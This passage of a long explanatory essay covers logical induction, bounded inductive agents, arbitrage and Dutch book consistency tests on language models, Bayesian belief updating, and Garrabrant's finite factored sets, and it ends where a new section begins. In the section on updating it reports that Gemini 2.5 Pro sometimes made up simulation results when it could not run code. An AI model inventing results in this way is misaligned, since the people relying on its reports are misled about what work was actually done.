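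The bundled example makes two updates about the colour of the sky. After the first update, the price of "the sky is blue" is 1, and the price of "the sky is blue or the sky is green" is 0. These prices are inconsistent, because "blue" implies "blue or green". A trader could sell a share of "blue" for a dollar, get a share of "blue or green" for nothing, and make at least a dollar in every possible world. After the second update, the price of "blue" is 0 and the price of "blue or green" is 1, which is at least consistent.

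The absurd prices aren't necessarily a bug. The program only has to defeat the traders it has received, so the two prices may stay inconsistent until one of those traders bets on the connection between them. The toy program confirms that the construction runs on two or three sentences, and it shows what the criterion permits early on. It can't show that the prices become sensible on a useful timescale, because with only a few hand-picked traders, the result depends mostly on which traders were chosen.

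### Why no finite record can test the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, a logical inductor remains one after every price on day 23 is set to zero. This is roughly because a trader can gain only a limited amount from finitely many days of bad prices, and the criterion rules out only unlimited gains.

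Any price lists for the first billion days, followed by the prices of a logical inductor, therefore still form a logical inductor, while a billion days of excellent prices followed by nonsense do not. So no finite record of a system's probabilities can show whether it meets the criterion. No finite record can rule out AIXI either, but that is because AIXI's prior can be chosen freely, whereas the logical induction criterion doesn't depend on any finite initial stretch of prices.

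A system's design can sometimes show whether it is a logical inductor when its record can't. Consider a language model with fixed weights and a fixed way of reading off its probability for a statement, and suppose it could read statements of any length. If we treat these probabilities as market prices, they never change. For the model to be a logical inductor, they would therefore have to be 1 for every theorem of arithmetic and 0 for every refutable statement. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable statements by querying the model, which is known to be impossible. So no such model is a logical inductor, however good its judgement. The criterion applies to reasoners that keep thinking about the same questions, and it is of little use for ranking systems that don't.

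The logical induction criterion doesn't specify a particular trader, a budget, a number of bets or a level of profit that counts as failure, so an experimenter has to choose these to get a finite test. Researchers make these choices when they check language models for arbitrage, meaning combinations of bets that profit whatever the truth is. They are testing a consequence of good betting that was known long before logical induction. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used arguments of this kind to defend ordinary probability theory in the first half of the twentieth century.

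Garrabrant and colleagues present the algorithm as an ideal, not a tool, and acknowledge that it can't direct its own effort. Someone interested in a single conjecture can't make it concentrate on related statements. They propose a more modest experiment that would take a narrow domain and a collection of very fast traders, then find roughly stable prices with a standard method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. They left open whether such a system would learn to respect logical patterns. The experiment would be worthwhile, and unlike a direct test of the criterion, it could fail. A success would mainly support the idea of letting simple programs bet against shared prices, and wouldn't change the guarantees about the limit.

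### From beliefs to decisions

Logical induction gives the robot beliefs, but the robot also has to choose a room. An obvious way to choose is to pick the action with the highest expected reward according to a logical inductor's prices. However, bad reward estimates for actions the robot doesn't take can go uncorrected, because those actions never produce the evidence that would correct them. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid this problem by judging an agent only on the rewards it receives.

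Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it chooses an option and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Instead of traders there are hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for it. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

```
No overestimation:   the average of (estimate − reward) over the first T rounds has
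                     no positive limit as T grows

Coverage:            if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely
                     many rounds, the agent tests its advice, and the running total of
                     (reward − promise) over the tests falls without limit in those rounds
```

The agent may keep ignoring a hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent expects, but only if tests keep showing that the actual reward falls short of the prediction.

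One example is a choice between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π. An agent with unlimited computation should calculate the digit. An agent that can't predict such digits should take the certain 0.6, because the bet is worth only 0.5 on average. A hypothesis that recommends the certain reward and predicts 0.6 is always correct, so the agent can estimate less than 0.6 in only finitely many rounds. Since the agent also mustn't overestimate in the long run, it has to earn at least 0.6 on average, and it can do that only by nearly always taking the certain reward.

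The theory also handles decisions whose payoffs depend on what the agent itself chooses. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical truth would know its choice in advance and would have a reason to choose differently, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5 in almost every round.

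Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account, and in every round it bids the reward it predicts or its account balance, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that overestimates its rewards runs out of money, but a small regular allowance lets it try again occasionally. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the average loss per round from these retries does too.

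These agents take much less computation to run than a logical inductor. The auction needs no fixed point, grid of prices or list of possible worlds. With 1,000 active hypotheses that each take a second to run, a round takes about 1,000 seconds on one processor, plus some simple bookkeeping. In general, if every hypothesis runs in time at most proportional to g(t) in round t, the agent needs time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q(t) must grow without limit but can grow arbitrarily slowly.

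Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the extra factor can't be eliminated entirely. If the agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never test that hypothesis, which violates the coverage condition.

The agent can learn slowly even though each round takes little computation. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Hypothesis number 1,000 would need about 10^260,000 rounds to save up for a single bid of 0.6 from its allowance alone. Dividing by the square root of n instead of n also satisfies their conditions and cuts the wait to about 90 billion rounds, but the agent then spends more rounds on bad advice. A designer could avoid most of the delay by putting promising hypotheses near the top of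 the list, as the user of the Python program does by choosing the traders.

Unlike a logical inductor, the agent has no system of probabilities that becomes consistent over time, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether one could add such a requirement. The agent is also short-sighted, because it learns to maximise only the current round's reward. If the robot had to go a minute without power to reach a better charger, the agent would learn to stay where it was.

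Both conditions concern the long run, so they are no easier to test than the logical induction criterion. If an agent makes terrible choices in the first million rounds and this has no effect on later rounds, those choices don't change whether it meets either condition. The auction is easier to investigate. An experimenter could run it with a few hundred hypotheses on a real series of decisions and compare its rewards with those of standard algorithms for combining expert advice. Oesterheld and colleagues list the theory's use in real-world systems among their open questions.

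## Betting-consistency tests on language models

No finite record can test the logical induction criterion, so experimenters have to test a weaker condition. They pick a few related statements, get a language model's probability for each, and treat these probabilities as betting odds. They then calculate how much profit a trader could guarantee at those odds, regardless of which statements are true. Philosophers call a set of bets that profits in every case a Dutch book.

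Most researchers who run these tests don't present them as tests of logical induction. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) cites the older Dutch book arguments, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) starts from a theorem of de Finetti's. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) does draw the connection, and replaces logical induction's polynomial-time traders with traders who can bet on only a few statements at once. When a model fails, this shows only that its answers, under that wording, don't fit any single probability distribution. The failure isn't evidence against logical induction, which concerns behavior in the limit and isn't a theory of language models.

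### The price of a statement and its denial

Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.6 and gives its denial 0.6 as well. At fixed prices, a trader could sell a one-dollar share in each for $1.20, pay out exactly $1, and repeat this forever. To get a finite number, Paleka and colleagues imagine a market maker who starts from the model's probabilities and changes the prices as the trader bets. A trader who moves a price from p to q earns, in dollars,

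```
log( q / p )                if the statement is true
log( (1 − q) / (1 − p) )    if it is false
```

The arbitrage metric is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee in every logically possible outcome. If a is the probability of a statement and b the probability of its denial, it equals

```
V(a, b)  =  −2 · log( √( a(1 − b) ) + √( (1 − a)b ) )
```

If exactly one of two statements is true and both are priced at 0.6, the trader does best by lowering both prices to 0.5. The trader then loses 0.18 on the true statement and gains 0.22 on the false one, for a sure profit of about 0.04. If the prices are 0.5 and 0.6, the trader moves them to about 0.45 and 0.55 and makes about 0.01 whichever statement is true. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check.

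The metric penalizes the same error more heavily near certainty. Probabilities of 0.89 for a statement and 0.01 for its denial add up to 0.90. They miss the correct total of 1 by 0.10, as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but yield a larger profit, 0.057. This is reasonable, because a 1% chance that the denial is true conflicts badly with an 11% chance that the statement is false.

### Ten checks on the models of 2024

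Negation is one of ten checks. Others require paraphrases to get the same probability, or "A and B" to be no more probable than A. The conditional check requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of "A and B". The expected-evidence check requires the probability of A to equal the average of its probabilities given B and given not-B, weighted by the probabilities of B and not-B.

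The team took questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. GPT-4o combined them into logically related groups. The forecasters were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview, some with instructions to reason first, and they answered each question in a separate query. Most answered 5,000 groups of questions, 500 for each check, but o1-preview answered only 500 groups in total because of its cost.

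Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed more than half of the negation checks. The team tested whether consistency predicts accuracy by correlating the arbitrage metric with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes. On the questions from forecasting sites, the correlation was 0.92 for the conditional check but only 0.14 for the "or" check. On the news questions, the correlation fell to 0.71 for the conditional check and was −0.36 for the negation check, meaning that forecasters with worse negation scores tended to be slightly more accurate.

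The average over all ten checks correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 and 0.49 on the two sets of questions. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, correlated with it at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency was therefore only a slightly better guide to forecasting skill than general knowledge, and the sample had at most 15 forecasters, several of which shared an underlying model.

Tests like these are cheap to run. One group for each of the ten checks takes 30 questions in total, an average of three per group, so 5,000 groups take 15,000 queries. Paleka and colleagues estimate that 49 calls to GPT-4o-mini cost about two cents, with 600 input and 600 output tokens per call. At that price, a full run costs about $6, not counting the work of writing the questions. With a model a hundred times as expensive, it would cost about $600. The cost rises in proportion to the number of questions, whereas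 logical induction's search for prices grows exponentially with the number of sentences.

### Correcting a forecaster by arbitrage

Removing incoherence should also improve accuracy. Suppose a model gives both a statement and its denial a probability of 0.6. Whichever is true, the squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If the model gave both 0.5, the total would be 0.50. *Are language models rational?* (2024) uses the general form of this argument to defend applying the laws of probability to language models, or at least those fine-tuned for truthfulness.

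Paleka and colleagues tried to exploit this with ArbitrageForecaster. It takes a question, generates related ones, and asks an ordinary model about all of them. Its forecast is the new price that the trader in the arbitrage metric would set for the original question. Further rounds can each correct the output of the previous one. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on the news questions before correction and after four rounds of correction on one type of check.

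| | No correction | Corrected on negation | Corrected on paraphrase | Corrected on expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation checks failed | 43% | 9% | 44% | 53% |
| Paraphrase checks failed | 27% | 17% | 3% | 18% |
| Expected-evidence checks failed | 27% | 25% | 28% | 20% |
| "And" checks failed | 20% | 65% | 12% | 5% |
| Conditional checks failed | 88% | 96% | 95% | 87% |
| Average profit, all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
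| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Paleka and colleagues found that each correction reduced failures on its own check but did not reliably improve accuracy or results on the other checks. Correcting on negation led to much worse results on the "and" checks and less accurate forecasts. Correcting on expected evidence worked better. It lowered the average profit on all ten checks but had only a small effect on accuracy.

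The argument from squared errors guarantees only that the answers improve as a group, which may explain the poor result for negation. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to a true statement and 0.5 to its denial. The trader moves these to 0.75 and 0.25, which improves the answer about the denial but worsens the answer about the statement. ArbitrageForecaster returns only the answer about the statement. If models answer negated questions less accurately than ordinary ones, the correction combines that answer with a less accurate one.

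Applying all ten checks together would take 49 calls per question for one round and 49^4, or about 5.8 million, for four rounds. Four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question, even with GPT-4o-mini.

Training a model to forecast accurately may be a better way to make it consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on forecasting questions, then ran Paleka and colleagues' checks on it. Arbitrage profits fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "and" check, though results on the negation check got worse.

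### Newer models and separate conversations

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each model saw a stock's returns for the past 60 days and gave probabilities for 14 events about the next day's return, with a separate session for each event. Andrews and Sarkar then used a linear program, a standard method for optimising under constraints, to find the most profitable combination of bets on all 14 events, rather than checking one rule at a time. This takes little computation because the events distinguish only four possible outcomes.

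In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to "a small fall or a small rise". A trader can buy a third of a share in each of the first two events and sell a third of a share in the combined one, for a guaranteed profit of 0.011 per dollar of total stake. This is also the smallest amount by which the three probabilities could be adjusted to make them consistent. These profits aren't comparable with Paleka and colleagues' metric, because the prices here stay fixed and the stake is limited instead.

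The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B was therefore more coherent on this task than any of the newer and more capable models. Even so, ranking the fifteen models by coherence gave a similar order to ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

In further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, incoherence depended heavily on how the questions were asked. It almost vanished when a single query covered all 14 events. It rose when the query contained an irrelevant remark, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning, and some remarks increased it about tenfold. Chance variation can't explain much of the baseline incoherence, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions.

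Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with questions about politics, technology and other events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, the three models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30.

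Passing a consistency test within one dialogue is weak evidence that a model has stable beliefs, because a model that has just assigned 0.6 to a statement only needs to subtract from one to get the probability of its negation. Asking the two questions in separate sessions is a harder test, and a more relevant one for a system that answers many users or works across many conversations.

Some incoherence between sessions may even follow from predicting text well. Dragonevskiy considers training data from two authors who write equally often, one asserting a statement and the other denying it. The first uses a formal style 60% of the time and the second 40%. An ideal predictor would assign the statement a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after an informal one. A trader could then buy a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true for 40 cents, sell it for 60 cents, and keep 20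 cents whether or not the statement is true. Getting closer to an ideal predictor, as in the work on approximating Solomonoff induction, would not remove this inconsistency, even though the style of a user's question is no evidence about the answer.

### Coherence without knowledge

A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, so passing them doesn't show that a model's answers are informative. A pass also covers only the kinds of question in the test.

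Dragonevskiy's training experiments show that a model can learn to give consistent probabilities without giving accurate ones. The method penalises a model for the profit that a trader could make from its answers about a statement and its denial, or about the same statement in Russian and English. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the typical profit on a statement and its denial fell from 0.331 with ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts to 0.003 with the penalty. But in two of the four runs, the model's answers to questions that required a chain of inferences were no better than chance. Either every probability moved to 0.5, or the answers were extreme and consistent but had little to do with the truth.

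Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities mostly solved this problem. Eight of ten runs then met the stability standard set in advance, and average accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. Used by itself, the accuracy penalty reduced the negation profit by a factor of 2.4, but only the penalty on trading profits reduced the inconsistency between languages. The method was less stable on a 7-billion-parameter model with settings tuned for the smaller one.

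Dragonevskiy also measured models before training and found almost no incoherence in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on most checks within a single language. However, almost all of the model's probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0 and 1 can easily satisfy the coherence rules even when they are wrong, so a low incoherence score should be reported with a measure of accuracy.

No test of this kind can cover every combination of bets on a large set of statements. Checking fixed-size groups of statements takes polynomial time, but checking whether a whole set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, like the satisfiability problem that logical induction's Budgeter has to solve. A practical test must therefore limit the trader to certain bets, as Paleka and colleagues do with their ten checks.

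### Updating on evidence

A model's probabilities can be consistent at one moment and still change incorrectly in response to new information. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) tested this on models of up to 14 billion parameters that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. For example, it measured how the odds between Shakespeare and Jane Austen as a speaker's favourite author changed after the speaker mentioned liking "social observers". Bayes' theorem gives the correct change, based on the probabilities the model assigns to a fan of each author making that remark.

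The correlation between the actual and correct changes in odds, on a logarithmic scale, rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. But all the models changed their odds too little. For that Qwen model, the slope of actual against correct changes was 0.48, so where Bayes' theorem calls for odds to change by a factor of 100, they typically changed by a factor of about 9.

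Filbry and colleagues tested newer models in an invented world with eight classes of protein. A model chose experiments, saw the results and stated its probability for each class. The prompt contained everything needed to calculate these probabilities exactly. Without reasoning, all the models gave the correct class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than did an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, newer models came close to the exact probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program's results.

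A harder version required numerical simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes made up simulation results. With Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program. How well the model updated on these problems therefore depended heavily on how much computation it could do before answering.

Models that perform well on short problems may do worse over longer interactions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied Imran and colleagues' measure to games with hidden information and found that updating became less Bayesian as the interaction went on. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) builds on a related test, in which a model extends a sequence with its own predictions. These predictions add no information about the world, so the model's probabilities should not drift in any direction on average. Falck and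 colleagues had earlier found that language models violate this condition.

### Confidence about open conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a current model on unproved mathematical statements, the main subject of logical induction. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average probability was 62%, which implies about 54 successes, but it settled only nine.

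The probabilities were still informative. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. Some of the overconfidence may come from how the conjectures were selected. If a model's estimates contain random errors, a list of problems with high estimates will include many that it has overestimated. A random sample of conjectures would avoid this bias.

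The study measures the model's confidence that it can settle a conjecture, whereas a logical inductor's prices concern whether the conjecture is true. A model could be sure that a conjecture is true but also sure that it can't prove the conjecture. *OEIS Open*, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, could be used for a closer test. Adamczewski (2026) reports that language models settled 147 of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, with a budget of $50 per attempt. The conjectures are written in Lean, so a computer can check each proof.

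An experimenter could ask a model trained before those results for the probability of each conjecture and, in a separate session, of its denial, using 984 queries in total. The negation check would work for all 492 conjectures, including the unsettled ones. The 147 results would also allow a test of calibration, such as whether about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% are true. The settled conjectures are probably easier than the rest, so good calibration on them might not extend to the others.

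Calibration is also hard to judge when statements depend on one another. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner who assigns 50% probability to each of a billion sentences, nearly all of which turn out true together. Those probabilities can be sensible beforehand, even though the reasoner's record looks terrible afterwards. The same problem arises on a small scale in Khaitan and colleagues' study, where five of the nine successes came from two groups of linked problems.

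## Finite factored sets and inferring time from data

A log of where the robot went and when it charged doesn't show what depended on what. Causal graphs can recover some of these dependencies from statistics, but only after somebody has chosen the variables. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Garrabrant tries to infer the order of events without variables chosen in advance. In *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), a talk transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he says he hopes to help align advanced AI by first becoming less confused about intelligence, optimisation and agency.

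### What causal graphs take for granted

Causal discovery software takes a table with one column per variable and returns a causal graph, or several graphs that fit the data equally well. The programs rely on d-separation, a rule for determining from a graph which variables are independent and under what conditions. In a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, the variables A and C are related but become independent once B is known. In a collider A → B ← C, the variables A and C are independent but become related once B, their common effect, is known.

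*A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes two standard algorithms, Peter-Clark (PC) and Fast Causal Inference. Both first determine which variables to link, then give the links a direction. PC starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes it if the two are independent, either unconditionally or given some of the other variables. If A and C are both linked to B but are independent when B is ignored, PC marks B as a collider by pointing both links at it.

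This works only if every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, an assumption statisticians call faithfulness. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists several ways it can fail, including paths that cancel out, "exclusive or" connections and variables that are functions of other variables.

The last of these matters most here. Suppose a table has one column for the charger's room, one for the robot's room and a third that records both. Given the third column, the first two are fixed, and a fixed quantity is independent of everything. PC therefore deletes the link between the charger and the robot, even if a lamp in the charger's room guides the robot there. When some variables determine others, generally no causal graph satisfies both faithfulness and its converse, that separation in the graph implies independence in the data.

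An analyst would leave out the redundant column, but choosing the columns already involves some causal reasoning. Garrabrant gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons from the wrong variables. Considering every variable one could define instead would bring in many that are functions of one another, which causal graphs handle badly.

### Worlds, factors and histories

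A factored set starts from a finite set of possible worlds. Here each world is written as two digits, the charger's room followed by the robot's room, with 0 for left and 1 for right. The four worlds are 00, 01, 10 and 11. A variable is a partition, which sorts the worlds into groups, one for each value of the variable. X sorts them by the first digit, Y by the second, and V by whether the two digits are equal, which happens exactly when the robot charges. Four worlds have 15 partitions.

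A factorisation is a set of partitions that works like a coordinate system. Each partition has at least two groups, and choosing one group from each partition always leaves exactly one world. X and Y form a factorisation. So do X and V, because the charger's room and whether the robot is charging together determine the robot's room. Y and V form a third, and the fourth and last is a single partition that puts every world in its own group. Eight worlds have 1,681 factorisations and sixteen have about 1.8 × 10^11, but a prime number of worlds has only the single-partition kind.

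The factors play the part of independent sources of randomness. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines its value, and the other definitions follow from it:

```
h(A)  =  the smallest set of factors that determines A

A is orthogonal to B       if   h(A) and h(B) have no factor in common
A is strictly before B     if   h(B) contains all of h(A) and at least one more factor
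```

If the factors are X and V, then h(X) = {X}, h(V) = {V} and h(Y) = {X, V}. X is orthogonal to V, and both come before Y. If the factors are instead X and Y, they are orthogonal and neither comes before the other.

A 2024 reformulation, factored space models, describes the set of worlds as a product of smaller spaces, one per factor. It keeps the term "history" but replaces "orthogonality" with "structural independence". The new name is better because it distinguishes independence due to the structure from independence that holds only for particular probabilities.

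"Before" here depends on which factors determine a variable, not on clock time. Whether the temperature is above 20 degrees can never come after the temperature itself, because anything that determines the temperature also determines whether it is above 20. Garrabrant suggests that the order can also show which concepts are more basic. His example is a symbol that is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. An artificial concept, "bleen", applies to the symbol if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. Colour and number each have one factor in their history, while bleen has both, so bleen counts as derived in the theory.

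Conditioning complicates histories because learning a fact can tie separate factors together. The factors in a variable's history given an event must determine the variable within that event, and if we take those factors from one world in the event and the remaining factors from another, the result must also lie in the event. Suppose the factors are X, which side the charger is on, and V, whether the robot is charging, and we learn that the robot is on the right. The possible worlds are 01, where the charger is on the left and the robot isn't charging, and 11, where the charger is on the right and the robot is charging. Taking X from the first and V from the second gives a robot charging on the left, which contradicts what we learned. The history of X given this event is therefore {X, V}. The same is true of V, so X and V are no longer orthogonal, as one would expect of two causes with a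 known common effect.

In slides for a talk, Garrabrant matches the terms used for causal graphs with his own. The right-hand column applies his terms to the robot, with X and V as factors.

| Causal graph | Factored set | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen collection of variables | Every partition of the worlds | X, Y, V and 12 others |
| Directed path | Time | X before Y, V before Y |
| No common ancestor | Orthogonality | X and V |
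| d-separation | Conditional orthogonality | Fails for X and V given Y |

### Two bits and their order

Suppose the lamp is faulty and lights the correct room on nine days out of ten, wherever the charger is. The robot always goes to the lit room. The charger is on the left on 30% of days. A typical log of 1,000 days would look like this:

| | Robot on the left | Robot on the right |
|---|---|---|
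| Charger on the left | 270 | 30 |
| Charger on the right | 70 | 630 |

The robot charges on 270 of the 300 days when the charger is on the left and on 630 of the 700 days when the charger is on the right. Both are 90%, so X is independent of V. Y is not independent of V, because the robot charges on 79% of the days when the robot itself is on the left and 95% of the days when it is on the right.

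Garrabrant proves that X must come before Y in any factored set in which X is orthogonal to V and V isn't constant. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in X's history must be in the history of Y or of V. X and V are orthogonal, so none of these factors is in V's history, and all of them must be in Y's. The same argument with X and V swapped shows that V's history is also contained in Y's. Since V isn't constant, its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in Y's history but not in X's, so X's history is a proper subset of Y's.

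The argument allows for any amount of hidden structure, such as the lamp, which doesn't appear in the log. The true factored set may have many more elements than the four observable worlds, as long as each element corresponds to one of them.

A causal discovery program that receives only the columns X and Y can't determine their order. The two are dependent, but the charger's room could influence the robot's, the robot's could influence the charger's, or something hidden could influence both. If somebody adds V as a third column, PC finds the order, because X and V are independent and each is linked to Y, so both arrows point at Y. The advantage of factored sets in this example is therefore smaller than it first seems. They include V automatically, along with the 12 other partitions, whereas a person has to think of giving V to PC. Giving PC all 15 wouldn't work, because one of them records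 the entire world and so determines all the others.

Garrabrant's second example adds a third bit, Z, which could be a camera's report of where the robot is. If X and V are each related to Z but independent of it given Y, and Y doesn't fully determine Z, then X comes before Y and Y before Z. To show that these facts are consistent, he uses a factored set with 12 elements, which map to eight observable worlds. Its third factor has three values, which here would mean that the camera reports left, reports right or reports the truth.

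### The fundamental theorem and a missing step

Garrabrant's fundamental theorem of finite factored sets links structure to statistics. A probability distribution fits a factored set if the probability of each world is the product of the probabilities of its factor values.

```
A is orthogonal to B given C   if and only if, in every distribution that fits the factored set,

P(a and c) · P(b and c)  =  P(a and b and c) · P(c)     for all values a, b, c
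```

The second line is the usual definition of independence given C. The proof turns events into polynomials. Let p and q be the probabilities that the charger is on the left and the right, and let c and w be the probabilities that the lamp is correct and wrong. The event "charger on the right" is qc + qw, which factors into q × (c + w), a part about the charger times a part about the lamp. The event "robot on the right" is qc + pw, which doesn't factor this way. This corresponds to the fact that learning the robot's room makes the two factors dependent. Orthogonality given C is equivalent to an identity between such polynomials. Independence in every distribution means that the two sides are equal for all positive values of the probabilities, so they are the same polynomial and the identity holds.

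The corresponding theorem for causal graphs is that d-separated variables are independent in every distribution that fits the graph, while variables that aren't d-separated are dependent in at least one. The 2024 work proves that structural independence is equivalent to statistical independence in every distribution that factorises over the factored space. This result includes the graph theorem as a special case and also covers variables that are functions of one another, so it applies to coarse and detailed descriptions of the same system at once.

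The words "every distribution" are an obstacle to inference, because a log comes from only one distribution. A person could produce the same log by letting the robot choose a room first and then placing the charger. The person would place it on the left on 79% of the days when the robot is on the left, and on the right on 95% of the days when the robot is on the right. Y would then influence X. Critics of the example have pointed out that such a process is possible, so the conclusion needs a further assumption that rules it out.

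The assumption is that the independence is not a numerical coincidence. Matthias Mayer, who works on the framework, explains for a generalised version of the example that if a causal model makes the independence structural, meaning that it doesn't depend on precise probabilities, the first variable is always an ancestor of the second. In the rival process, the independence does depend on precise probabilities. If the robot went right on 50% of days instead of 66%, with the same rule for placing the charger, it would charge on 95% of the days when the charger was on the left and 82% of the days when it was on the right. In the original process, both figures stay at 90% however often one moves the charger. A second log from a period with different frequencies could therefore help to distinguish the two processes, and would be better evidence than the assumption.

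There is a mathematical reason to think coincidences are rare. If two variables are not structurally independent, they can be independent only where some polynomial that isn't always zero equals zero. Such points take up no volume in the space of possible probabilities, so probabilities drawn at random from a continuous range would have zero chance of landing on one.

But real probabilities don't always arise that way. Suppose the charger is equally likely to be in either room. Then the robot charges on 90% of days in each room, so Y is independent of V, just as X is. X's independence from V implies that X is strictly before Y, and Y's implies that Y is strictly before X, so no factored set fits both. If the lamp is also correct only half the time, all four worlds are equally likely, and Garrabrant acknowledges that the theory has no reasonable way to handle this distribution. PC also does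 poorly, because it finds every pair independent and deletes all three links. Fair coins and balanced experiments are common enough to make this a practical weakness.

It also blocks one use Garrabrant had in mind. After discovering logical induction, he and his colleagues considered using its prices to infer which mathematical facts depend on which. Causal graphs were unsuitable because so many mathematical statements are logically functions of others. Factored sets remove that difficulty, but he expects logical inductors to often produce the uniform distribution on four worlds. For example, two unrelated binary digits of π that nobody can predict would each have a price of about 50 cents, which gives that distribution.

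Limited data add a separate problem. With 1,000 days, the difference between the two charging rates has a standard error of about two percentage points, which is too large to tell whether the rates are both 90% or are 90% and 89%. In the second case X and V are dependent, and the proof that X comes before Y doesn't apply. Distinguishing the two cases with confidence takes about 100,000 days. Even then, a smaller dependence could go undetected, and the proof requires exact independence.

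### Agents in a known factored set

If the factored set is already known, several questions about agents reduce to checking independence. One is whether an agent observes an event, as Garrabrant defines it. Suppose a robot's policy can depend on the colour of a lamp, and let A be the part of the policy that applies on days when the lamp is green. The robot observes that the lamp is green if A is orthogonal to the lamp's colour and if, on other days, A makes no difference to anything the robot cares about. The robot can then choose A as if the lamp were certainly green, because its choice can't matter otherwise.

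The definition gives a clear answer in counterfactual mugging, a well-known puzzle. A predictor flips a coin. On tails it asks the agent for money, and on heads it pays the agent only if the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that sees tails hasn't observed the coin in Garrabrant's sense, because its choice still affects what it gets on heads. The agent has seen the coin in the ordinary sense, so the definition captures when an agent can safely ignore the other possibilities, which isn't quite the same as seeing.

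A similar check shows when a "what if" question has a definite answer. Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable if its value fixes the value of every factor in its history. With X and V as factors, X is counterfactable, so "what if the charger had been in the other room?" has a definite answer, found by changing X and leaving V alone. Y is not counterfactable, so "what if the robot had been in the other room?" is ambiguous. Either the charger was elsewhere or the lamp made a different choice, and these give different answers about whether the robot charges.

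A factor belongs to a variable's history if changing that factor alone can change the variable, so a program can do these checks by comparing pairs of worlds that differ in one factor. With 16 worlds and four binary factors, there are only 32 such pairs. Conditional histories take more computation because the program also has to check the mixtures, but it always finishes on a finite set.

The sets can become very large, however. Suppose a causal graph has one binary effect and five binary causes. The effect can have a different probability for each of the 32 combinations of causes, so a general conversion needs 32 binary factors for the effect and five for the causes. These 37 factors produce 2^37, or about 1.4 × 10^11, worlds. A program that compares a billion pairs per second would need about 42 minutes to find one history by going through all the worlds. A person can read the same information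 at a glance from the graph, which has six variables and five arrows. A program can avoid listing the worlds if each variable is given as a formula, but deciding whether a factor can ever change a formula's value is as hard in general as the satisfiability problem.

### The cost of inferring a factored set

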